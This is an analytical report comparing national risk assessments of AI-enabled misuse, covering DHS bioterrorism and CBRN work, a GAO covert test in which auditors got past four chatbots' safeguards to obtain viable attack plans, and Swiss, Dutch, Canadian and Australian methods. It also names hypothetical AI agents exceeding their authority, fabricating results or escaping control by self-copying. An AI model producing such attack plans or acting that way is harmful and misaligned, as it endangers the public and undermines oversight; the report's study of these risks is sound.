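After the limited reports of 2012, managers told the team to address the review's criticisms before issuing another complete assessment. BTRA 5.0, the first edition to respond to the review in full, came out in May 2017. It included models of an adversary that picks the best strategy for its own objectives, which DHS used to estimate how terrorists would choose targets and transport materials.

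Officials told GAO that they had acted on 12 of the committee's 13 recommendations. They had not followed the advice to stop collecting ranges for each probability, because DHS wanted to keep a record of how confident the experts were. GAO did not check whether the changes solved the problems.

BTRA 5.0 was much larger than the first edition. It contained over 5 billion scenarios, of which about 600,000 had predicted effects on health or the economy, and the computer calculated the consequences of each of these 10,000 times. But only 15 experts, selected by DHS, responded to the survey. Repeating the calculations can show how the results vary if the experts' estimates are right, but it can't correct errors in those estimates. DHS did start recording whether each answer came from official reporting or the expert's own opinion, which lets users see where evidence is limited.

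GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found mixed evidence that the results guided decisions. By then DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments, including the material threat assessments. GAO compared the assessments with 12 plans for responding to CBRN attacks and seven programmes for detecting or responding to such attacks.

| How DHS used the assessments | Response plans | Programmes |
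|---|---|---|
| Directly | 2 | 1 |
| Indirectly or in part, according to officials | 7 | 5 |
| Not at all | 3 | 1 |

GAO could not verify the indirect use of the assessments in the seven plans, or their partial use in three of the five programmes, because officials had no record of it. For two of the three plans that did not use the assessments, officials said they had not known the assessments existed. Only one programme, an air-monitoring system, used the assessments directly. DHS used the assessments' rankings to confirm that the system could generally detect the highest-risk agents.

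GAO recommended written guidance on when and how officials should use the assessments. DHS agreed, but in April 2016 it suspended work on the guidance indefinitely while it developed new tools, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. The new tools were supposed to estimate how much CBRN risk each of 102 DHS programmes could remove. These estimates would depend heavily on how the model treated attackers who change their plans.

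The assessments had more influence on research. By 2017, DHS's biodefence laboratory chose its studies of biological threats mainly to fill gaps that the BTRA had revealed, and gave priority to uncertain data that strongly affected the estimated harm. Since the 2010 edition, the laboratory's work had updated 62 data points on eight agents. A model can be useful for this purpose even if nobody trusts its total, because it shows which missing facts would change the estimate most.

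### Current assessments and AI

In 2017 DHS was planning a sixth version of the BTRA that would better model attacks on agriculture. In 2019 it merged several existing efforts into a programme called Probabilistic Analysis for National Threats, Hazards and Risks, according to AFCEA's *Planning for Surprise Permits DHS Pandemic Pivot*. The name suggests that DHS continued to calculate probabilities. In March 2024 the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office told Congress that it carried out national CBRN risk assessments, the main one being the CBRN Strategic Risk Assessment Summary (CWMD, 2024).

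This shows that DHS was still assessing CBRN risks in 2024, but not whether it still ran the event tree, whether the newer summary contained calculated probabilities, or whether either took account of AI. GAO's description of the 2017 edition, which predates today's AI models, does not mention AI. DHS examined AI and CBRN threats in a separate 2024 report.

In an event tree, AI could affect how often groups try to attack, which option they choose, whether the attempt works and whether the authorities stop it. Some nonprofit researchers now use similar chains of probabilities to study AI. In the example, if AI tripled the chance of technical success with option A, expected deaths would rise to 111 per attempt, provided the group's choices stayed the same. If the group noticed the improvement and always chose A, the figure would be 150. If the authorities also used AI to halve their chance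 of failing to stop the attack, the figure would fall to 75.

AI might also weaken DHS's 2008 reply that terrorists would not have the modelling to work out which choices do the most harm. Attackers who could get good advice from an AI model would be closer to the well-informed adversary the committee had in mind.

Relative results would be a poor way to track any of this, because they change only if AI helps attackers more with some biological agents than with others.

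## US Homeland Security assessments of AI, weapons and infrastructure

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required DHS to study how AI might affect CBRN threats and required the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. DHS had issued its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006 and already had a method for turning expert judgements into expected deaths. But its main warning about AI and CBRN weapons did not include a numerical estimate, and auditors found that none of the infrastructure assessments measured the level of risk.

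### The 2024 report on AI and CBRN weapons

DHS delivered its report to the White House in April 2024, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024), and published it that June. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which also ran the department's national CBRN risk assessments, wrote the report. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* attributes the publication to apparent suggestions from presidential advisers.

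CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) reports that the office consulted AI and CBRN specialists from DHS, the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories and universities, as well as outside organisations that test models. It says the work focused on chemical and biological agents. A similar range of people could have supplied numerical estimates, as the experts behind the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment did.

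DHS warned that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by making malicious actors better at devising and carrying out CBRN attacks, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). The word "may" has no percentage range on the American intelligence scale, and the quoted sentence includes no time period or estimate of deaths. The warning could not be converted into a British likelihood score without further information.

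The warning rests mostly on the concern that AI would lower barriers to entry. Mary Ellen Callahan, whose office wrote the report, said in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that it would do so for all actors, including malicious ones. Access to a laboratory was still a hurdle, but Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, could let someone develop weapons components without attracting attention.

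How much the risk rises when one barrier is lowered depends on how many people other barriers still stop. Suppose 1,000 people would like to carry out a biological attack. Twenty of them have the knowledge, ten have access to a laboratory, and eight have both. If AI gives everyone the knowledge, the number of people with knowledge rises 50-fold, but the number with both rises only from eight to ten. If cloud laboratories then give another 90 people access, the number with both rises to 100. Without AI, the same laboratories could have added at most 12, because only 12 people have the knowledge but no laboratory. Any estimate of AI's effect therefore needs an explicit assumption about laboratory access.

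According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*, DHS was concerned about AI combined with existing limitations in US biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement. DHS also thought AI could help defenders prevent attacks, so the net effect on risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

The department's recommendations built on voluntary safety pledges that AI companies had already made to the White House. Callahan said the aim was to balance containing the risk with encouraging innovation, particularly in chemistry and biology.

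Officials can often justify a cheap safeguard without a precise probability. If a safeguard costs C a year and prevents a fraction r of attacks that would each do harm worth L, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of an attack is above

C / (rL).

Suppose a safeguard prevents half of all attacks, and each attack would do $10 billion of harm. If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, it breaks even when the chance of an attack is 0.2% a year. If it costs $1 billion a year, it breaks even at 20%. A warning that AI "may" create new risks could be enough to justify the cheaper safeguard but not the more expensive one.

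### Risk assessments for critical infrastructure

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, dams and financial services. Nine federal agencies lead efforts to protect them. The executive order gave these agencies 90 days, until 29 January 2024, to assess the risks of AI in each sector, and required them to repeat the assessments every year. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure, which is part of the government facilities sector.

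The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, coordinated the work and sent out a template. Its guidance divided the risks into three categories:

- attacks using AI, whether physical or cyber
- attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure
- failures in the design or operation of AI systems

Only the first category is AI-enabled misuse. If an agency gave a single likelihood for "AI risk" in the water sector, it could include the chance that a treatment plant's own software fails without an attack. The agency would have to break the figure down by category before anyone could compare it with the British score for cyber attacks on water.

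GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) audits all 17 assessments. GAO drew six activities from federal guidance on risk assessment, checked the list with specialists inside and outside GAO, and looked for each activity in each assessment. Because the audit tested only for completeness, an assessment could have received credit for a badly estimated likelihood.

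| Activity | Fully addressed, out of 17 | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identified uses of AI in the sector | 17 | none |
| Identified potential risks, including likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | none measured both probability and harm |
| Identified ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Matched those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

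Most of the assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, but only one gave a likelihood. None fully addressed the third activity, so even the one that gave a likelihood must have left out something else. GAO did not name the sector because the assessments may contain sensitive information.

GAO's criteria also used "likelihood" in two senses. For the third activity, it meant the conditional probability that a threat is capable of exploiting a weakness, and for the fourth, the absolute probability that the harmful event occurs. An agency that reported only the conditional probability would satisfy part of the third activity, but it would also need to know how often attackers try in order to evaluate the level of risk.

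Agencies listed many protective measures, such as testing AI systems, installing backups and adding ways to shut down a compromised system. But GAO found that agencies could not fully match these measures to risks, partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. One agency listed measures against attacks using AI without connecting them to the attacks it had described. A water company reading such a list would not learn which measures to take first.

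### Why the likelihoods were missing

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short, that uses of AI were changing quickly, and that they had little data. CISA officials said there was little historical data to base the assessments on, and that this might not change.

These difficulties are real, but they only partly explain the result. One agency gave a likelihood within the same 90 days. British officials also have little data on attacks but still assign each one a probability band. A band such as 1–5% is wide enough for a rough judgement, and an agency can add a confidence rating to show how weak the evidence is.

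The template probably mattered more. It had sections for the method, uses of AI, risks and protective measures. Neither it nor the accompanying guidance covered likelihood, the level of risk or how to match measures to risks. Most agencies said they had followed the template, and their assessments closely match it. Between 15 and 17 of the assessments fully addressed the method, the uses and the measures, while none fully addressed any of the three activities that the template omitted or only partly covered. If DHS had included a five-point likelihood scale in the template, all 17 assessments would probably have given likelihoods, though some might have been little better than guesses.

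The assessments still gave a useful general picture. CISA combined them into a cross-sector analysis, which DHS used to write safety guidelines for infrastructure owners in April 2024. The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. They also consistently regarded AI as a way for adversaries to expand and improve their existing cyber methods, much as Britain's NCSC did a year later. The agencies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had all received the same guidance, which already included attacks using AI as a category.

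CISA revised the template in August 2024 to request specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and protective measures matched to uses of AI. It also added a quantitative element, such as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the new version still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. In November, DHS issued a framework on responsibilities for the use of AI in infrastructure. According to CISA officials, the framework covered impact but not likelihood.

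GAO recommended that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps and share the new guidance with every lead agency. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025.

### After the order was revoked

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that required annual AI assessments on 20 January 2025, shortly before the second round of sector assessments was due. A 2021 law still requires the lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors, which can include AI, but it does not require a separate AI assessment. The revocation did not change the findings of the CBRN report, which was already complete.

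GAO's recommendation was still open in February 2026, after the order had ended, when DHS gave a new completion date of 31 March 2027, two years later than the original one. The explanation GAO recorded concerns a different document, an April 2024 national security memorandum on protecting infrastructure. The administration had paused work on the memorandum while it reviewed federal policy on preparedness and infrastructure. DHS did not expect final guidance from that review until June 2026, and said agencies would then need more time to plan and carry it out.

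If DHS meets the new date, the improved guidance will arrive more than three years after the first assessments. GAO's record of the recommendation's progress contains no mention of a second round of assessments.

### The covert test of four chatbots

GAO has since produced some evidence of its own on AI-enabled misuse. Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to describe how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and do economic harm. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, published on 18 November 2026, describes tests from that spring.

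After discussions with experts, the auditors chose two scenarios, an attack with explosives intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They used surveys and web traffic to identify the four most-used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once, without telling the companies. The published results label the platforms only as A, B, C and D, so readers can't tell which product gave which answer.

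All four platforms produced information that GAO judged usable for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO had planned to stop a test after 24 working hours if it had obtained nothing feasible. The platforms' safeguards responded in every test, for example by refusing requests, but the auditors got past them. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

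GAO called the plans "viable". The commentator Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, quotes GAO's definition, which is that someone with the information "would likely be able to carry out" the resulting plans. The definition covers how feasible the plans are for someone who tries. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on things such as the weather and the police. GAO did not give a percentage for "likely".

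GAO's auditors checked whether the plans were feasible, which makes their finding much stronger than a count of alarming answers would have been. They consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and they visited locations. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. GAO built no devices and acknowledged that it could not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time.

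Four successes in four tests is also hard to reconcile with safeguards that nearly always work against a persistent user. If each test had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of succeeding in all four would be p⁴, which is below 5% only when p is below about 47%. But the result can't distinguish a 60% success rate from a 100% one, and it is even weaker evidence about any single platform, because each was tested only once, on one scenario.

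### How the companies responded

The four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the spring. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), they also said they continually test their systems and use several layers of protection. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail. GAO's results apply to the versions it tested, and a later version might do better or worse.

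The most important objection, which the companies make in Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), is that GAO had no control group to show whether a person could have found the same material with a search engine. They are right that the test did not measure uplift, which would have required GAO to give the same task to similar people with and without AI and compare their results.

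According to its summary, GAO acknowledged that the information was not new but said the chatbots had assembled it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The "weeks or months" estimate did not come from the covert tests. If the comparison is right, the time saved could matter a great deal, since slower planning gives an attacker more opportunities to give up or get caught.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company treats as lower risk and moderates under different rules. This limits what the test shows about users elsewhere, but the objection is less reassuring about attackers in the United States, who could open the same kind of account.

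OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and concluded that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is a failure rate of 0.9% per response, whereas GAO's failure rate per test was 100%. Both can be correct. If each response had an independent chance of 3 in 325 of falling short, the chance of at least one failure in 325 responses would be

1 − (1 − 3/325)³²⁵ ≈ 95%.

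Real responses are not independent, because a user can learn from each refusal. The calculation still shows that a failure rate can be very low per response but high per conversation. A published safeguard failure rate is hard to interpret unless the company states whether it is per response or per conversation.

### From a viable plan to the probability of an attack

GAO concluded that misuse of AI "represents a growing risk to national and economic security" (quoted in Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO's tests alone can't show that the risk is growing, because GAO ran them during a single spring and had no earlier round for comparison. They also can't show how large the risk is.

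A simple model shows what is missing. Let N be the number of people each year who seriously intend an attack, v the share who obtain a viable plan, t the share of those who go on to attempt it, and s the share of attempts that succeed. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

A = N × v × t × s.

GAO's result is evidence that v is high for people who use AI and persist. It gives no values for N, t or s, or for v among people who use only a search engine.

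In the invented figures below, 40% of would-be attackers can obtain a viable plan without AI, and all can with it. A quarter of those with a plan attempt an attack, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The last two columns show the chance of at least one successful attack in a year, assuming attacks are independent.

| People who intend an attack each year | Expected attacks without AI | Expected attacks with AI | Chance of an attack without AI | Chance of an attack with AI |
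|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 39% | 71% |

GAO could have obtained the same test results under the assumptions in either row. AI multiplies the expected number of attacks by 2.5 in both, but the chance of an attack with AI is 5% in one and 71% in the other. The multiplier is also uncertain. If 90% of would-be attackers could already get a viable plan from a search engine, AI would raise the expected number of attacks by only about 11%.

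The model also treats t and s as fixed, which they may not be. Someone who receives a detailed plan within a day may be more willing to act. An attacker could make mistakes by following a plan that sounds more reliable than it is, or attract police attention by asking a chatbot for help.

GAO found the same gaps in the sector assessments. An attack on the grid planned with AI falls under the first of CISA's three categories, and the covert test offers some evidence about whether attackers could plan one. An official assessing the energy sector would still need to estimate how many people might try and how much damage they would cause if they succeeded. The test provides even less evidence about the CBRN threats in DHS's 2024 report, because neither scenario involved such weapons and the barriers are different. For example, suitable laboratories and biological materials may be much harder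 to obtain than the supplies for a conventional attack.

Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, said that if Congress does not act, it is a question of "when, not if" someone uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. She gave no timeframe, so the claim is compatible with a very wide range of risks. An attack with a steady 1% chance each year has about a 10% chance of happening within ten years and a 95% chance within 300. Her argument for stronger safeguards is better supported, since the test directly checked whether the existing ones worked. Raw Story reports that she wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards and to require companies to report illegal activity to the police.

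Such reports would help measure the quantities that GAO did not. According to ABC News, authorities say that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, and an AI company disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. A consistent count of such cases would give a minimum number of attempts, but it would not show how many AI had caused, because some of the attackers would have gone ahead without it.

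## National risk assessments in Switzerland, the Netherlands and Canada

British officials give most attacks in the public register a probability range, despite having little data on them. Swiss officials, who also have little data, instead rate how plausible an attack is on a scale without percentages, and they plot attacks on a separate chart from floods. Dutch analysts estimate the likelihood of deliberate threats, as the British do. In Canada, a government foresight organisation surveyed about 500 people on what they thought might happen.

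### How Switzerland rates plausibility

Switzerland updates its national risk analysis every five years. The latest edition, *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025*, came out on 2 March 2026, according to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis* (2026). The edition covers 44 hazards, of which 11 are deliberate: eight kinds of terrorist attack, a cyber attack, civil unrest and armed conflict.

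Experts outline a "significant", a "major" and an "extreme" version of each hazard but score only the major one, which is serious enough to matter nationally. They meet in workshops of six to 25 people, where each person first writes down most of their estimates alone. The group then discusses the estimates, starting with the lowest and highest, and tries to agree on a value.

For natural hazards and accidents, the experts estimate how often the scenario would happen. The flood scenario, for example, is high water expected once in 300 years. For deliberate events, they rate plausibility instead because, according to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), attackers are unpredictable, their willingness to act changes, they react to new security measures, and there are too few cases for statistics. The office cites a 2011 paper, co-written by the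 risk matrix critic Louis Anthony Cox, on how probabilistic methods can mislead terrorism analysts.

The plausibility rating is the average of two indices, each running from 1 to 5:

P = (I + F) / 2.

I stands for attackers' intent and ability. It reflects current intelligence and similar attacks anywhere in the world, including foiled ones. F stands for how feasible the scenario is in Switzerland, regardless of who attempts it. Experts consider technical requirements, such as knowledge and equipment, and operational ones, such as money, people and training.

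| Rating | Value of P | Signs of intent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible | 5 | undeniable | easy |
| Plausible | 4 or 4.5 | undeniable to clear | easy to challenging |
| Quite plausible | 3 or 3.5 | clear to none | easy to complex |
| Somewhat plausible | 2 or 2.5 | clear to none | challenging to complex |
| Hardly plausible | 1 or 1.5 | none | complex |

The Swiss adapted this approach partly from Britain, but they do not use the British step of converting the judgements into a percentage. Omitting it represents the state of the evidence more accurately, but makes the result much harder to use.

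### What a plausibility rating leaves out

A frequency can be multiplied by damage to give an expected loss. The office's main report, which appeared under its German name as the Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz's *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), does this for the hazards that are not deliberate:

| Scenario | Frequency | Damage (CHF) | Expected loss per year (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
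| Pandemic | once in about 30 years | 100–300 billion | about 8.8 billion |
| Power cut | once in about 30 years | 3–10 billion | about 260 million |
| Earthquake | once in about 1,200 years | 100–300 billion | about 130 million |

A reader can't calculate the expected annual loss from an attack using its plausibility rating. A hypothetical attack that would do CHF 5 billion of damage has an expected loss of about CHF 167 million a year if it happens once in 30 years, which is more than for the earthquake, but under CHF 2 million a year if it happens once in 3,000 years. A rating of "somewhat plausible" is compatible with either frequency. The rating also has no time period, so a reader can't tell whether it refers to the next two years or the next twenty.

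The Federal Office for Civil Protection says the two scales can't be compared. But its public brochure, *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026), describes pandemics and electricity shortages as "by far the greatest risks to Switzerland", based on a ranking of expected losses that leaves out all 11 deliberate hazards. One of these, armed conflict, would do more damage than any other scenario in the analysis, including a pandemic, for which the figures imply damage of roughly CHF 260 billion. Even if a conflict that damaging happened only once in 2,000 years, its expected losses would match those of the earthquake, which ranks eighth.

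Averaging the two indices is also a problem because an attack needs both a willing attacker and a workable method, so a very low value for either should keep the whole rating low. Under the Swiss formula, determined attackers with an almost unworkable plan (I = 5, F = 1) get a 3, the same as moderately motivated attackers with a moderately difficult plan.

The formula also limits how far AI could raise the rating of a new kind of attack. Such an attack has no precedents, and if the intelligence service has also seen no sign of anyone planning it, its I score would be 1. Even if AI made the attack easy and raised its F score from 1 to 5, the rating would rise only to 3.

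The Swiss method measures harm better than the British one, whose impact scores stop rising at 1,000 deaths. The Swiss put deaths into eight classes, the highest starting at 10,000, and count each death as CHF 7.4 million of damage. If AI raised the toll of a biological attack from 2,000 to 20,000 deaths, the damage counted for deaths would rise from about CHF 15 billion to CHF 148 billion.

That would require the experts to score such an attack, which they currently don't. Their virus scenario is a release of smallpox at a travel fair, with no further cases after 90 days. They lowered its estimated damage in this edition because they no longer assume that it becomes a global pandemic. The pandemic scenario does involve an unknown pathogen, but it is classed as a non-deliberate hazard. Neither scenario therefore covers a deliberately released pandemic, and the British register has the same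 gap.

### AI in the Swiss analysis

None of the 11 deliberate scenarios is about AI-enabled misuse, so the Swiss analysis does not rate it. The Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz mentions AI mainly as one of several technologies that are changing warfare, and as converging with robotics and biotechnology in ways that bring both opportunities and risks. A chart of how long-term trends may affect particular hazards covers digitalisation and autonomous robotics but not AI. The office could have drawn on *Trend Analysis Civil Protection 2035* (2024), in which its partners at ETH Zurich included a chapter on "Big Data and Artificial Intelligence".

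AI seems more likely to affect the cyber attack scenario than any other. In it, attackers hit public bodies and several industries over months, and the stock exchange closes for two days. The experts rated individual cyber attacks "highly plausible", since they already happen regularly, but the combined campaign only "somewhat plausible". They thought the campaign would be very complex to carry out, and they had no concrete indication of a likely perpetrator. AI agents that could run many intrusions at once would reduce that complexity, but the experts would still have no indication of who might attempt the campaign.

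The experts lowered the plausibility rating of an anthrax attack because anthrax had become much harder to obtain or produce in recent years. This suggests that controls on materials can outweigh easier access to knowledge, though it doesn't show that AI is harmless.

The Swiss also dropped their scenario of a data centre failing and losing all its data, partly because cloud services had made it out of date. A few months later, the British added a cyber attack on data centres to their register. The scenarios differ, since the British one involves theft by attackers, but the contrast shows how much a national list depends on its compilers' judgement.

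### The Dutch government-wide analysis

The Dutch equivalent is the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (government-wide national security risk analysis) of 2022. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid prepared it for the NCTV, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security. The network's members include the public health institute RIVM, the research organisation TNO, the Clingendael institute for international relations, and both Dutch intelligence services. The country's security strategy for 2023 to 2029 is based on this analysis.

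The Dutch analysts write scenarios, including ones about hostile acts by other states, and estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, as the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Themarapportage internationale en militaire dreigingen* (2022) explains. In principle, this lets them compare attacks with floods, a comparison the Swiss rule out. But their method is open to the Swiss objection that giving a likelihood for a deliberate act may suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

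The Dutch likelihoods are too old to reveal much about AI, since they date from 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. Officials have since published two updates. The first, *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), reviews changes in the 2022 themes. For example, it reports that climate change is still accelerating and may have larger effects than analysts had thought. It also covers organised crime, which had no theme of its own in 2022. That omission matters for AI-enabled misuse because criminals are among the most active users of AI for fraud and hacking.

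The second update, from December 2024, is about AI itself. *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence") considers AI's effect on each kind of security that the Dutch government wants to protect. It places hackers' use of language models and AI in warfare under territorial security, and dependence on large technology companies and foreign suppliers of AI under economic security. As the title suggests, the Dutch treat AI as strengthening existing threats, much as the British do.

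### Canada's survey of disruptions

Canada took a different approach in *Disruptions on the Horizon*, published in 2024 by Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight organisation. Policy Horizons described a set of possible disruptions as if they had already happened, then surveyed around 500 officials, outside contacts and foresight experts. Respondents rated how likely each disruption was, how much impact it would have and when it could occur, and judged which other disruptions it would make more likely. Policy Horizons Canada (2024) notes that the report does not necessarily reflect the government's views.

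AI does much better here than in the European lists. The magazine Canadian Government Executive (2025) printed the ten disruptions with the highest combined likelihood and impact, and three of them bear on AI-enabled misuse:

| Rank | Disruption | Could occur in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 3 years |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 years |
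| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 years |

Counting from 2024, these dates are 2027, 2028 and 2030. The first disruption involves a flood of content made by people and AI. Energi Media's *Misinformation, ecosystem collapse headline assessment of Canada’s disruption risks* reports that it was the only one in the survey rated high for both likelihood and impact. None of the three disruptions covers AI misuse alone. "Runs wild" could mean accidents, crime or very fast adoption, and the cyber attacks could happen with or without AI.

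The ratings seem to lie close together. Energy Skeptic's *Government of Canada disruptions on the horizon*, a post on a personal website, lists approximate values that appear to come from the report's chart. "Food is scarce" has an impact of about 4.1, and "Men are in crisis" has an impact of 3. A gap of about one point between a food shortage and a social problem suggests that the ratings provide a rough ordering at best.

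A survey like this is weaker evidence than a scenario assessment, mainly because the respondents may not have the same event in mind. One person might take "cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure" to mean a hospital that is offline for a day, and another a national blackout lasting weeks. Swiss experts' ratings differed widely between events, from the highest of five ratings for single cyber attacks to the second lowest for a coordinated campaign. More respondents would not solve this problem, because the average of 500 answers about different events is still hard to interpret.

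The dates have a similar weakness. If half the respondents expected AI to run wild in 1 year and half expected it in 11 years, the average would be six years, just as it would be if everyone had answered six. The dates also estimate when a disruption "could" occur, so they don't measure how likely it is.

The survey is still a cheap way to notice a subject that official scenarios have missed, and its question about connections has no public answer in the British register. A respondent who thinks that uncontrolled AI would make cyber attacks more likely is judging a conditional probability, though without giving its size. Repeating the survey could at least show whether opinion was shifting. The federal catalogue lists Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the horizon* (2024) as an annual report but shows only the 2024 issue.

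### The same rise in risk under each method

If AI doubled the chance of a coordinated cyber attack over two years, from 2% to 4%, Britain's likelihood score would stay at 3, because both figures fall in the 1–5% band.

Dutch analysts could raise their estimate for the scenario only when they next scored it. Until then, a trend analysis could report that the threat was growing.

In Canada, respondents would have to learn of the change from the news or their own work, and few people can tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance. If one in ten respondents raised their rating by one point, the average would rise by 0.1.

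The Swiss result would depend on why the chance had doubled. If AI had made the campaign easier to run, experts might raise feasibility by one point, which would add half a point to the overall rating. A scenario at 2.5 would then move to "quite plausible", while one at 2 would remain "somewhat plausible". If twice as many groups were planning such a campaign and the authorities had not noticed, the rating would not change.

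## An Australian test of the UK method on AI threats

No government covered so far has published both a likelihood and an impact for AI-enabled misuse as a risk in its own right. In August 2025 an Australian charity, Good Ancestors, tried to produce both in its Australian AI Legislation Stress Test, which had 64 outside experts apply Britain's scoring method to AI. The experts estimated a 40–50% chance that AI would cause harm in Australia within five years by giving people access to dangerous capabilities. A British risk with that percentage would get the top likelihood score, but the Australian figure covers a longer period and a much broader event than British scores do.

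### Who ran the test and why

The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, had argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" (University of Queensland, 2026). It wanted the government to pause its planned rules for high-risk AI until a "gap analysis" had identified which risks existing regulators could not handle. The charity Good Ancestors offered the Stress Test as that analysis. It used the British national risk assessment as its benchmark because Australia had none, according to *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist presenting the results.

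Good Ancestors is a charity that campaigns for an Australian AI Act, so it had a stake in the outcome. Its submission to the Department of Home Affairs, *Horizon 2* (2025), lists the panel's fields as AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. The press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), adds that the panellists came from universities, law firms and AI laboratories. Neither document explains how the charity recruited them, how many people it approached or how many declined. The contributors named in the press release include the head of AI safety at a non-profit and an AI governance researcher, who may well be more worried about AI than most specialists in national security or law.

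### The five threats and the harm scale

Two of the five threats are AI-enabled misuse. "Open-weight misuse" means that people remove the safeguards from a model whose parameters anyone can download, or add dangerous abilities to it. "Access to dangerous capabilities" means that models help more people carry out cyber attacks or build CBRN weapons. The other three threats, which need no malicious user, are agents that make errors or fabricate results, agents that exceed their authority, and loss of control, in which a system escapes its developers, for example by copying or improving itself.

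For each threat, the experts judged whether government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it happened. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in economic cost.

The death bands are exactly those of the British register, and the cost bands also match at about two Australian dollars to the pound. The labels, however, do not:

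| Deaths | Economic cost | Stress Test label | British label and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | under A$20 million | limited | minor (1) |
| 9–40 | A$20–200 million | moderate | limited (2) |
| 41–200 | A$200 million–2 billion | significant | moderate (3) |
| 201–1,000 | A$2–20 billion | severe | significant (4) |
| over 1,000 | over A$20 billion | catastrophic | catastrophic (5) |

Anyone who matches the two scales by label will be off by one level for most threats. Good Ancestors also kept the British death bands, although Australia has only about two-fifths of Britain's population. Relative to population, 1,000 deaths in Australia are equivalent to about 2,500 in Britain.

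### The results

| Threat | Median likelihood over five years | Experts who chose 55% or more | Experts who rated the harm significant or worse | Experts who rated government measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 55–75% | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 40–50% | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 55–75% | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 40–50% | 33% | 77% | 84% |
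| Loss of control | 10–20% | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The figure for unauthorised actions is inferred from the press release, in which four of the five threats were at least a realistic possibility. The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top policy priority. Their median severity rating for this threat was "severe", meaning 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion of damage a year, and 42% thought the harm would be catastrophic.

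The median expert chose the phrase "realistic possibility", which means 40–50%. This range does not show how far the experts disagreed. A third of them chose a phrase that means at least 55%.

The ratings of government measures are the survey's most one-sided result and the most widely repeated. The Lowy Institute, a think tank, cited the vast majority who considered current measures inadequate when it drew on the survey in 2026. The ratings are useful evidence that the people surveyed were dissatisfied, but they don't enter the risk calculation. Someone could reasonably rate measures inadequate against a threat with a 1% chance of happening.

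### Converting five years into two

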